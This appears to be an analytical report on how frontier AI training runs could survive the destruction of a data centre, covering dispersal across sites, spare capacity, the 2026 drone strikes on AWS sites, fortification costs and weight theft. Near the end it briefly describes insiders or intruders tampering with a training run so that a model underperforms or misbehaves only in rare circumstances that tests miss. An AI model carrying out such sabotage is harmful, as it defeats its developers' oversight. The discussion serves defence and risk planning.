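Developers usually spread a run across sites because they can't get enough power in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, puts the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. NVIDIA also mentions limits on cooling and space. Sensitive data can be another reason. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that American weapons laboratories trained jointly by exchanging weights, so that their data could stay where it was.

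Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split Gemini 2.5's training among several nearby buildings. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, according to *multicluster training*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. The page also quotes a paper on synchronous jobs that fill several data centres on the same electricity grid, where one power failure could stop them all. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* reported in 2024 that Anthropic was also preparing to train across campuses.

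In late 2025 Microsoft linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working on one training job and gives land and power as the reasons for the distance. In that article, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says the GPUs update the model in lock step.

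The linked sites are therefore a series system, in which losing any one site stops the run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the network between the sites highly resilient, which protects a run against a broken cable but not against a fire that destroys a site. Microsoft also chose Atlanta for its reliable grid and left out on-site generators and battery backup for the GPUs there. It expects the site to have power 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Leaving out the backup saves money if outages are accidental, but the 99.99 per cent figure can't be used to predict what would happen if someone attacked the grid.

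None of these companies' accounts describes a frontier run that continued after losing a site. Google is probably closest, since its elastic method can already continue with fewer slices. But Douillard presents Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches Google is exploring, not as the way it trains Gemini. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google designed its new Virgo network to make a whole campus work as a single system. This adds capacity, but it also means the buildings share more infrastructure.

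A developer that trains at several sites to get enough power has already bought most of what it would need to survive the loss of one. How easily it could continue training depends on how it distributed the model. If every site holds a complete copy, any remaining site can supply the latest state. If each site holds only some of the model's layers, the developer can restore the lost layers only from a checkpoint.

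### What dispersal costs

Epoch AI has estimated the cost of a very large synchronous training run across distant sites. Its hypothetical cluster draws 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites are connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. They spend about 5 seconds on each batch, then exchange updates to a model with 72 trillion parameters.

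Distance itself is a minor problem, because a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from the amount of data. Keeping each exchange below a quarter of a second requires a bandwidth of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this would cost $410 million ($290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches), which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. The exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

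Actual networks may cost far more. Transformer quotes an analyst who says Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion, although these connect its data centres for many purposes. Epoch AI also says its estimate leaves out permits in many jurisdictions, more complicated checkpointing and extra points of failure in the network. It expects companies to prefer single campuses and to spread a run across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place, most likely at scales above 10 gigawatts.

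The $410 million buys capacity but doesn't protect against losing a site, because a run on this network would still need all 23 sites at every step. Decoupled training needs much less bandwidth. Google calculated the bandwidth needed to train a model of 5 billion parameters across eight data centres, with one-second steps and the chips computing 95 per cent of the time. Synchronous training needs 198 gigabits a second, while decoupled training needs 3.3, or 0.84 if the sites compress their updates.

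Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way, using eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large synchronous run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. A better comparison is with a single data centre, where the learners trained at about the same speed. The test measured speed, and Google doesn't report cutting off a region during it.

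The bigger drawback may be that the model learns less from the same amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one DiLoCo learner to eight has the same effect as dividing computing power by 1.5. If that applied to the 90-day run, it would need about 135 days to produce an equally good model, so the owner would be accepting a certain delay of 45 days to avoid a stoppage that might never happen.

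Google's benchmark results suggest a smaller penalty, but they are too coarse to be conclusive. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text raised its average score on text tasks by 6.7 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as much text would add little more than a point, and the scores of the two methods often differ by about that much in either direction. There is some evidence that longer training helps, since with 1.3 trillion tokens the decoupled version of that small model scored slightly higher on both text and images.

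Other results are mixed. According to the Google team, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found that a variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. Adding learners may also hurt performance somewhat. Google's small model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight, although the team expects larger models and more data to reduce the difference. An owner can't simply keep dividing a run into smaller pieces to limit the effect of losing one.

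Training over the public internet, with many small contributors instead of a few large sites, is further from the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models. That computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI thought these runs were unlikely to catch up this decade. It also doubted that frontier companies would want to train this way, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

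### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Much of a modern model's training happens after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes a large share of the computing, and the machines that do it hardly need to communicate with each other.

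Epoch AI says that in asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts often use weights that are two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the next version is on its way. In the largest decentralized example it found, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts had four times the computing power of those that updated the weights.

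If a site that only generates attempts disappears, the trainer receives fewer attempts and the run slows. If the trainer itself is lost, the whole run stops until another cluster can take over from a checkpoint. In a run with INTELLECT-2's proportions, the owner could therefore place four fifths of the computing at scattered, lightly defended sites and concentrate protection on the remaining fifth.

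This division may become more useful, because Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data instead of initial training. But developers that can keep all the work at one site may still do so, as Prime Intellect did when it ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

### What remains unproven

The models in Google's failure tests are tiny by frontier standards. Even the 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four regions is more than 30 times smaller than Meta's largest model of 2024, and Microsoft describes training jobs with trillions of parameters. The Google team argues that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is encouraging, but the evidence for this trend comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

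The simulated failures also removed slices at random, and the slices came back. Douillard reports that runs also continued after losing entire learners, which later rejoined. An attacker might instead strike several sites on the same day, or strike one while another was down for repairs. The algorithm doesn't require failures to be random, so training would probably continue, but with the long delays calculated above.

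Losing the synchronizer would be more serious. The Google team runs it on ordinary processors, which it considers much more stable than AI chips, and divides it into one part per learner. The design depends on a learner's part surviving when the learner fails, which is reasonable if a chip breaks but not if a fire destroys the building that holds both. After a failure outside the design's limits, the run has to restart from a checkpoint. Google reports no test in which the synchronizer failed, and an owner who spreads the learners over eight sites but keeps the synchronizer at one of them risks a failure there that could stop training at all eight.

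An intruder who controlled the synchronizer could alter the model at every site without stopping the run. An intruder at a single site could do similar harm more slowly, because every update a learner sends becomes part of the shared model. The merging rule depends on learners reporting their own work accurately, and the paper describes no test for false updates. Comparing updates from different learners may not expose a false one, since even genuine updates point in almost unrelated directions. Epoch AI believes that problems of trust won't prevent large-scale training over the internet, but the engineering evidence it cites concerns unreliable machines rather than hostile ones.

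Google's system records which learners took part in each update and when, so that engineers can repeat a run bit for bit. An operator who suspected one site might use this record to recompute a stretch of its work elsewhere and compare the results. The operator would need a trustworthy copy of the site's code and data, and could check only a sample, because the recomputation would take about as much computing as the original work.

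## What does it take to recover from the destruction of a whole site?

Google tested its training method against simulated failures, but in March 2026 real attacks damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, which rents out storage and computing power. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two of the data centres, in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed close enough to the third, in Bahrain, to damage it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

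Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. It divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that a region can keep running if one fails. In the UAE, the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once. The third kept working, but in a statement quoted in Nation Thailand's *Drones strike three AWS data centres in UAE and Bahrain*, Amazon admitted that some of its services depended on the damaged zones. Nearly 60 online services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. Several large UAE banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption.

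While others repaired the buildings, Amazon's engineers worked on the software. They prioritized the main storage and database services because many other services rely on them (Business Standard, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*).

The repairs took far longer than Amazon first expected. 404 Media quotes an early estimate of several hours and a later one of at least a day. By 3 March Amazon was warning of a "prolonged" recovery. At the end of April it expected repairs to take several more months, and its status page still listed 31 disrupted services, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Meanwhile the attacks continued. Bensinger (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, reported new disruption in Bahrain on 23 March. In April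 the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.

In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still mostly offline. On 15 September, Amazon announced that some customers' data were permanently lost. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), this includes everything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones but gave no completion date, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. At the end of October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported no further progress.

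Most customers had moved by then. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a statement from Amazon that these customers had restored backups in other regions or copied data they could still reach. They had many places to move to, since AWS had 123 zones in 39 regions. The law was sometimes a bigger obstacle than capacity, because some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. The UAE let some firms move their data abroad, according to Hindustan Times.

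### What the outage reveals about training runs

The strikes are good evidence that keeping a copy in another region protects data. Customers who had one kept their data, but even Amazon, with all its engineers and money, could not recover what existed only at the damaged sites. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, says that copies in different regions are the cheapest way to protect data, although moving data between regions costs more than keeping it in one. A training run can be protected in the same way by storing a checkpoint off-site.

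Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers also show that nearby duplicates can fail together. Amazon conceded that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). If, for example, each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail in the same month about once in 280 years. But AWS's UAE region, which opened in 2022, lost two zones on one day in 2026. A developer who spreads a run over several sites in one country may also be wrong to treat their failures as independent, because a war can disable all of them at once.

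The customers' success in moving doesn't show that an AI developer could move a training run and restart it quickly. A bank's software can run on ordinary servers in almost any region and needs a tiny fraction of the provider's capacity, but few sites have the chips and the fast shared network that a frontier run needs. None of the accounts of the strikes mentions a frontier run among the losses.

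The length of the outage is also an imperfect measure of repair time. Crews had to coordinate with local authorities and check that buildings were safe to enter, and drones returned while they were working. Amazon might have restored the sites sooner after an ordinary fire. But a site full of scarce AI chips could take longer to re-equip than one full of ordinary servers.

### Spares for broken parts and spares for lost sites

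An owner needs few spares for ordinary breakdowns. Epoch AI considers a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each), where about 20 nodes fail every hour. If replacing a node takes a day, about 480 are out of action at any time, so the owner needs about that many spares. Epoch AI gives this as 0.3 per cent of the cluster, although 480 out of 125,000 is closer to 0.4 per cent.

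A buffer of 480 would be slightly too small about half the time, because 480 is the average number under repair. If failures are random and independent, the number will typically vary by about 22 in either direction, and 550 spares would almost always be enough. That is still less than half a per cent. Epoch AI adds that the spare nodes can do low-priority work until the run needs them.

A few hundred spare machines can cover ordinary breakdowns because the failures are small and spread out over time, and repaired nodes return to cover later ones. When a site burns down, thousands of nodes are lost at once and none comes back for months, so the spare capacity has to be as large as the site.

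How much extra that means depends on the number of sites. Suppose an owner has N equal sites and wants the run to continue at full speed after losing any s of them. The remaining N − s sites must provide all the capacity the run needs, so the owner has to buy this much on top of it:

extra capacity = s / (N − s)

| Equal sites | Extra capacity to survive losing one | Extra capacity to survive losing two |
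|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | – |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 8 | 14% | 33% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

With five sites, surviving the loss of one takes 25 per cent extra capacity, about 65 times Epoch AI's buffer for broken nodes. The UAE strikes correspond to the "three sites, lose two" entry. To keep serving all its customers there, Amazon would have needed three times the capacity they were using.

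Having more sites makes spare capacity cheaper, as long as the sites aren't exposed to the same threat. The UAE is considering replacing a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a network of data centres around the country, according to a Reuters report cited by EnterpriseAM. The first gigawatt, already under construction, would probably stay where it is. An attacker would then have to hit more places, but all of them would still be within range of the same drones.

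Sites also differ in size. An owner with one large site and four small ones needs a spare as big as the large one, because an attacker can choose which site to destroy.

### When is a spare site worth its cost?

A simple break-even rule compares the cost of holding a spare with the delay it would prevent. The owner should hold one if

p × D × V > H

where p is the chance of losing the site during the run, D is the delay in days without a spare, V is the value of each day, and H is the net cost of holding the spare for the length of the run. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a 2 per cent chance, a delay of 180 days and a value of $50 million a day. The spare is then worth up to 0.02 × 180 × $50 million, or $180 million per run.

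The rule assumes that the spare is ready at once and always survives. If moving the run takes ten days, the spare prevents only 170 days of delay and is worth $170 million. If whatever destroys the main site has a one-in-five chance of also destroying the spare, the spare's value falls from $180 million to $144 million. Moving the spare to another country could therefore be worth up to $36 million.

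In this example, each expected day of delay adds $1 million to what an owner would pay for a spare. An owner who believed Amazon's early estimate of one day would pay $1 million, while one who expected a two-year rebuild would pay $730 million. Amazon's experience suggests that owners may greatly underestimate D.

D is the delay until the quickest alternative becomes available. This may be shorter than the rebuilding time if the owner can rent a cluster or use its next data centre. The loss also stops growing at some point, because a model that arrives years late is worth little. If the finished model is worth $12 billion, the loss reaches that amount after 240 days at $50 million a day. With a 2 per cent risk, a spare is then worth at most $240 million, however long rebuilding takes.

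These amounts are small next to the price of a large cluster. EnterpriseAM puts the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus at about $30 billion. If we assume the owner spreads this evenly over five years, an idle duplicate costs about $1.5 billion for a 90-day run. The $180 million in the illustration would cover an eighth of that. The duplicate would break even only if the chance of losing the site during a single run were about 16 per cent. Hindustan Times gives a higher price of at least $50 billion a gigawatt, which would raise the break-even chance to about 27 per cent.

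A spare is better value for a dispersed run. In the earlier example of a 90-day run at eight sites, losing one site delays the run by about 6.4 days on average if the other seven can carry on. With a 2 per cent risk at each site, the owner expects to lose 0.16 sites per run, so a ninth site would be worth about $51 million. A complete duplicate is worth $180 million but is eight times as large, so an eighth of it is worth about $22 million. The ninth site is worth more than twice as much per chip because it covers eight sites instead of one.

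However, keeping that ninth site out of the run makes sense only if the training method can't use the extra capacity or the owner would rather use it for something else. With all nine sites working from the start, the run finishes in 80 days instead of 90. In the unlikely case that a site is lost halfway through, it still finishes in 85.

### Spares that work for customers

AI developers also need chips to answer customers' requests, and those chips could take over a training run in an emergency, so the owner doesn't have to pay for an idle cluster. The net holding cost is only the cost of keeping the customer cluster ready to switch, plus any discount for customers who agree to interruptions.

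The benefit is smaller too, because the owner loses the customers' payments while the cluster is training. If those payments are R dollars a day, the rule becomes

p × D × (V − R) > H

Suppose a cluster would normally earn $20 million a day, and customers accept a 5 per cent discount in return for the owner's right to interrupt them. The discount costs $1 million a day, or $90 million over a 90-day run. If the owner loses the training site, it gives up the remaining $19 million a day, so the expected benefit is 0.02 × 180 × $31 million, or about $112 million. The arrangement is worthwhile, although the idle duplicate was not. If customers demanded a discount of 7 per cent, it would cost $126 million and the owner would do better without it. (The benefit rises slightly, to about $113 million, because the owner would have less revenue to lose.)

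Several things could stop the switch from working when the owner needs it. Customers may have contracts that guarantee service. A cluster built to answer requests can have too little network capacity between its machines to train a large model synchronously. Epoch AI points out that even running low-priority jobs on spare nodes depends on how well the scheduling software can stop one job and start another. Owners can find out whether the switch works only by rehearsing it, which interrupts service to customers.

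An attack could also drive up demand for the same chips. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon urged thousands of businesses to move elsewhere at the same time. They mostly needed ordinary servers, but AI capacity was already short. Justin Copie, whose company is an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce it is. A developer who waits until after an attack to rent replacement capacity may find none available.

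Developers could share a spare. Kevin Miller, chief technology officer of IFS North America, suggests in TechTarget that data centres might adopt a form of mutual aid, as electricity companies do. If four developers each face the 2 per cent risk in the illustration, and the risks are independent, the chance that two or more need the spare during the same run is only about 0.2 per cent. Each could therefore justify paying nearly $180 million for a share, and the total of roughly $700 million would cover almost half the cost of an idle gigawatt. But a war or a widespread cyberattack could hit several developers at once. They would also have to agree on who goes first and trust the operator with the weights of their most valuable models, which may be hard for competitors.

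### How long does rebuilding take?

An owner without a usable spare site has to repair or rebuild. Larry Hall, who sells space in underground bunkers, told Jones that an ordinary data centre takes an estimated 18 months to three years to build. Hall works outside the AI industry and his estimate is rough, but if it is about right, a 90-day run would be long out of date by the time a new site opened.

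The owner has to replace equipment as well as rebuild, and both take time. The largest transformers, which bring high-voltage electricity down to a level a site can use, are made to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more for them. Chips can be quicker to obtain, but the owner has to compete with other buyers. For a site abroad, an export licence may add to the delay, although new American rules in July 2026 removed that requirement for the Emirati company G42 and for American companies in the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM. Heavy worldwide demand for equipment and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have also delayed projects in the Gulf.

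The owner can usually order all of this at the same time, so the slowest item determines when the site reopens. In a hypothetical example, the building takes 18 months, the transformer 24 and the chips nine. Keeping a spare transformer in storage would let the site reopen six months sooner. By the break-even rule, with the earlier numbers, that is worth about $180 million if the run can't move to another site. Storing spare chips would save no time, and they would lose much of their value as newer generations came out. A transformer ages much more slowly and costs far less than a hall full of GPUs.

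Spare parts help most when the damage is partial. If a strike wrecks the power equipment but leaves the chips working, a stored transformer might bring the site back within weeks. Security analysts who spoke to EnterpriseAM recommended keeping spare parts on hand for this reason. If the chips have burned or been soaked by fire hoses, replacing the transformer won't be enough to restart the site.

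Rebuilding on the same spot also risks another attack. Suppose the attacker has a 3 per cent chance each month of hitting the site again, and rebuilding takes two years. The chance of finishing without another strike is then 0.97^24, or about 48 per cent. Iranian officials renewed their threats against the region's AI companies in October 2026, so an owner in the Gulf can't assume the first attack will be the last. Rebuilding somewhere else may be quicker, even if the permits and the power connection take longer.

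### Spare transformers against hardened ones

Electricity companies face a similar choice between protecting equipment and preparing to replace it. In 2015 Javier Salmerón and Kevin Wood, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled this choice for a grid under deliberate attack. The options were to harden equipment or to stock recovery transformers, portable units that crews can install much faster than normal replacements.

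In their model, the defender first decides how to spend a limited budget. The attacker sees the result and chooses the targets whose loss would do the most harm. The grid operator then reroutes power and installs whatever spares are available to keep as many customers as possible supplied. The defender therefore looks for the plan that leaves the least harm after the worst attack.

A small invented grid illustrates the choice between hardening and spares. Four transformers serve customers who need 400, 300, 200 and 100 megawatts, and the operator can't reroute power between them. Replacing a destroyed transformer ordinarily takes 400 days, but only ten with a recovery transformer. For the same price, the defender can either make two transformers indestructible or buy two recovery transformers as spares. The table gives the total shortage in thousands of megawatt-days (a megawatt-day is one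 megawatt missing for one day), assuming the attacker always picks the most damaging targets.

| Transformers the attacker can destroy | No defence | Harden the two largest | Two spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 280 | 120 | 7 |
| 3 | 360 | 120 | 87 |
| 4 | 400 | 120 | 127 |

Spares are far better than hardening against one or two losses, because crews can take them wherever the damage is. Hardening protects only the transformers it was installed on, so the attacker targets another one. Once the attacker can destroy more transformers than the defender has spares, each additional loss lasts the full 400 days, and hardening is slightly better against four losses.

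The spares must also fit the substation that needs them and survive until they are used. A transformer built for one voltage may be useless at another substation, and an attacker who knows where the defender stores the spares can destroy them first. If the attacker destroys both spares, the outcome is the one in the "no defence" column. Hardening also has an advantage in the first ten days, because a spare doesn't help a hospital that loses power before the crew arrives.

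A developer with several training sites can use one spare cluster to replace any of them, as long as the spare can run the same software and hold the same model. The developer then doesn't have to guess which site an attacker will choose. If a plausible attack could destroy three sites in a day, one spare would replace only one of them, and the developer would need either more spares or better protection for the sites it most needs to keep.

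## What does fortification cost, and what can only protection prevent?

A spare cluster lets a run continue after a strike, but it doesn't replace the destroyed site. Protection that works saves the building and the chips as well as time. The owner can't count on insurance to replace them, because data-centre policies almost always exclude war damage, according to *Nakon vojnih ciljeva, oni su sljedeći na meti*, an article in Forbes' Croatian edition.

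### Fences, walls and air defence

The cheapest layer keeps people and vehicles out. A manager at the security firm IronSite told Forbes that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, even at smaller facilities. Many sites also have blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Jones reports that the sites' owners bought these to protect against car bombs and smuggled explosives, and that missiles had not been a priority.

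John Bekisz, a security consultant at Guidepost Solutions, puts the cost of a full package at no more than 5 per cent of construction costs. The firm's *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* repeats the figure. Guidepost sells this kind of advice, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the price. Forbes also cites an estimate by the property company JLL that land, power and building cost $12 million per megawatt, excluding chips. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would cost $12 billion, and fortifying it would cost up to $600 million.

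The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus costs about $30 billion, so security on this scale would add 2 per cent, or 1.2 per cent at the higher price of $50 billion a gigawatt. Chips and other equipment account for $18 billion to $38 billion of the total, so even expensive fortification would cost little compared with the equipment it protects.

Forbes includes reinforced walls, sensors and access control in this package, but not defence against drones. Two suppliers price drone defence at several hundred thousand to several million dollars per site. Analysts who spoke to EnterpriseAM put nets and jamming at the cheap end, and systems that shoot drones down at the expensive end.

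An owner may not be allowed to buy air defence, the most expensive kind of fortification. In the United States, only certain government agencies may jam or intercept drones, and Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) describes aviation law as a severe limit on what operators can do. Gulf regulators are more permissive, according to a former DroneShield executive in Forbes. Jones also cites the analyst Jesse Marks, who argues that Gulf states have long defended refineries and desalination plants against missiles and could do the same for data centres. Air defence may therefore cost an owner little if existing defences already cover the site, while an owner elsewhere may be unable to get it at any price.

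Cheap defences also stop only some weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first drone strikes. Nets that catch small drones are unlikely to stop a cruise missile. Data centres can't be hidden or moved either, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out.

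Protection is easier to build into a site than to add later. Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that extra security at the largest existing sites would take significant time and effort. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, wants protection to start with the first design drawing and to cover substations, cable routes and every vendor with remote access (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026).

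### How much more does an underground site cost?

Larry Hall, the bunker seller, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened data centre underground costs more than $2,000 a square foot in the United States, twice the price of building above ground. A 100,000-square-foot shelter, about the historical average for a data centre, would cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. The cheapest facility his firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, at $45 million, or about $830 a square foot. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to complete, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary one.

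Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are far more pessimistic in *Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that construction can take three to five times as long as usual and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Applying that multiple to Hall's range for ordinary sites gives 4.5 to 15 years.

Neither estimate is well supported. Hall has built bunkers, but most of his clients want facilities smaller than a city block, and he has an interest in making bunkers look affordable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite no source for their figures, and high figures support their argument that fortification can't end states' vulnerability to sabotage. The estimates may also cover different things. Hall prices a concrete shelter, while Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind the world's largest supercomputer, and cooling that underground is a harder engineering problem. At the prices already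 given, a ten-gigawatt site would cost $300 billion to $500 billion above ground, so we can't infer much about the cost of digging from the total of several hundred billion.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a one-gigawatt site needs 4 million square feet of floor. At Hall's prices, the shelter costs $8 billion underground and $4 billion above ground. Building underground therefore adds $4 billion, which is 13 per cent of the cost of a $30 billion site or 8 per cent of a $50 billion one. This is a good deal more than the price of walls and guards, but much less than the value of the equipment. The estimate leaves out any extra cost of cooling, which could be large.

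Burying a data centre has drawbacks beyond the price per square foot. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a tenfold expansion in chips would make refitting an underground site prohibitively difficult, and owners of frontier clusters keep expanding. An attacker could also strike before the site is finished. In October 2026 Ukraine hit a Russian data centre under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An underground hall still draws its power from a grid on the surface, so an attack on the grid could stop the run without damaging the chips.

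### What the Gulf states have decided

The UAE has been considering underground construction since the Iranian strikes but has announced no decision. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites six unnamed people. Some of them said officials were considering building parts of the five-gigawatt project underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three said the redesign included interceptors and jamming equipment, and another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how these changes would affect the project's cost or timetable. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

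Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that Dubai's new main airport may also have underground parts. By late October the UAE had still not settled its plan for the campus, according to EnterpriseAM. G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, had both promised to harden their sites but had given no specifics.

Humain had earlier favoured dispersal. In March its chief executive said that it had secured more than 200 plots of land and was relying on distance and several fibre routes to limit disruption, according to DIGITIMES. No Gulf government has yet published a cost for an underground AI site. Such a figure could settle Hall's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues.

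### When is fortification worth its price?

We can also use the invented numbers from the break-even rule for spares to judge whether walls and bunkers are worth building. In that example, each 90-day run had a 2 per cent chance of losing its site, which would cause 180 days of delay at $50 million a day, or $9 billion. The owner completes about 20 runs in five years, so the chance of losing the site in that time is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 per cent. If the site cost $30 billion and has lost half its value by the time it is struck, the strike costs $24 billion including the delay. The expected loss over the five years is about $8 billion.

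The $600 million package pays for itself if it removes more than 7.5 per cent of that risk. Burial costs an extra $4 billion, so it has to remove half of the risk to break even, provided that the underground site opens on time. If the site opens 80 days late, the delay costs another $4 billion and burial would have to remove the whole risk to break even. The opening date is therefore likely to matter more than the construction cost.

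Fortification can still be worthwhile when the owner has a spare site, because a spare shortens the delay but doesn't prevent the loss of equipment. If a spare cut the delay from 180 days to ten, the strike would still cost $15.5 billion, nearly two thirds of the original loss. A developer that rents its chips, or whose government would replace them, has less reason to pay for fortification.

### What no backup can restore

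Unlike the losses discussed so far, which money can eventually replace, the theft of a model's weights can't be undone. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't help, because the owner still has the weights. The thief can run the model, copy it further, train away its safeguards and keep it for good. All spending meant to limit theft therefore has to go to protection.

Hendrycks and colleagues place attacks on AI projects on an escalation ladder that runs from spying to open hostilities. They put the theft of weights and the quiet degradation of training runs on the second rung, below visible cyberattacks and well below strikes on buildings. They base this order on argument rather than recorded cases, but a state would plausibly try the less provocative options first. If so, the harms that recovery can't undo would be among the most likely.

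Developers can recover from tampering only if someone notices it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders who alter weights or training data, and intruders who degrade a run so that the finished model merely underperforms. They add that training is unpredictable even without an attack, which makes sabotage harder to recognize. A saboteur might also try to make the model behave badly only in rare circumstances, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

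The later in a run an attacker makes a change, the more likely it is to reach the finished model. Suppose operators take ten days on average to notice tampering, with exponentially distributed delays. A change made on day 45 of a 90-day run has about a 1 per cent chance of going unnoticed until the end, while one made on day 85 has a 61 per cent chance. If the owner then tests the model for 30 days before releasing it, the chance that the day-85 change is still unnoticed falls to 3 per cent. This assumes that the tests would eventually catch the change, which is optimistic for damage designed to escape them. Once customers are using the model, the owner can withdraw it but can't reverse what it has already done.

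Physical fortification does little against either harm and mostly protects the part of the investment that an owner could rebuild. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an underground site remains exposed to insiders and hackers. The defences that matter include limits on who can read the weights, a second person's approval for changes to code and data, and close control of outside vendors.

### Every copy is something to steal

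These defences conflict with redundancy, because a full checkpoint is a complete copy of the model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an owner keeps ten copies in ten places and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18 per cent

Extra copies make a model harder to destroy, because an attacker must delete them all, but easier to steal, because a thief needs only one. If the copies share a login, they are easier to delete together, but the risk of theft may stay near 2 per cent because there is still only one login to break. To estimate the risk of theft, the owner should therefore count the places that can be accessed separately, not the files. Copies in the memory of neighbouring machines add little to this risk, because the model is already in that building.

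In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND advises developers to hold all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access, and to reduce how many people can reach them. RAND also defines five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Taken alone, the advice favours keeping one copy in one secure place, which would leave no backup if a saboteur destroyed it.

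An unencrypted off-site copy preserves a training run's progress if a strike destroys the main site, but it also creates a second place from which the model can be stolen. If theft would cost the owner $6 billion in lost advantage, a second site with a 2 per cent risk of theft adds about $120 million to the expected loss per run. If the chance of a strike is also 2 per cent, and a strike would erase an average of 45 days of progress at $50 million a day, the copy reduces the expected loss by $45 million. On these numbers, the copy does more harm than good, although storing it costs almost nothing.

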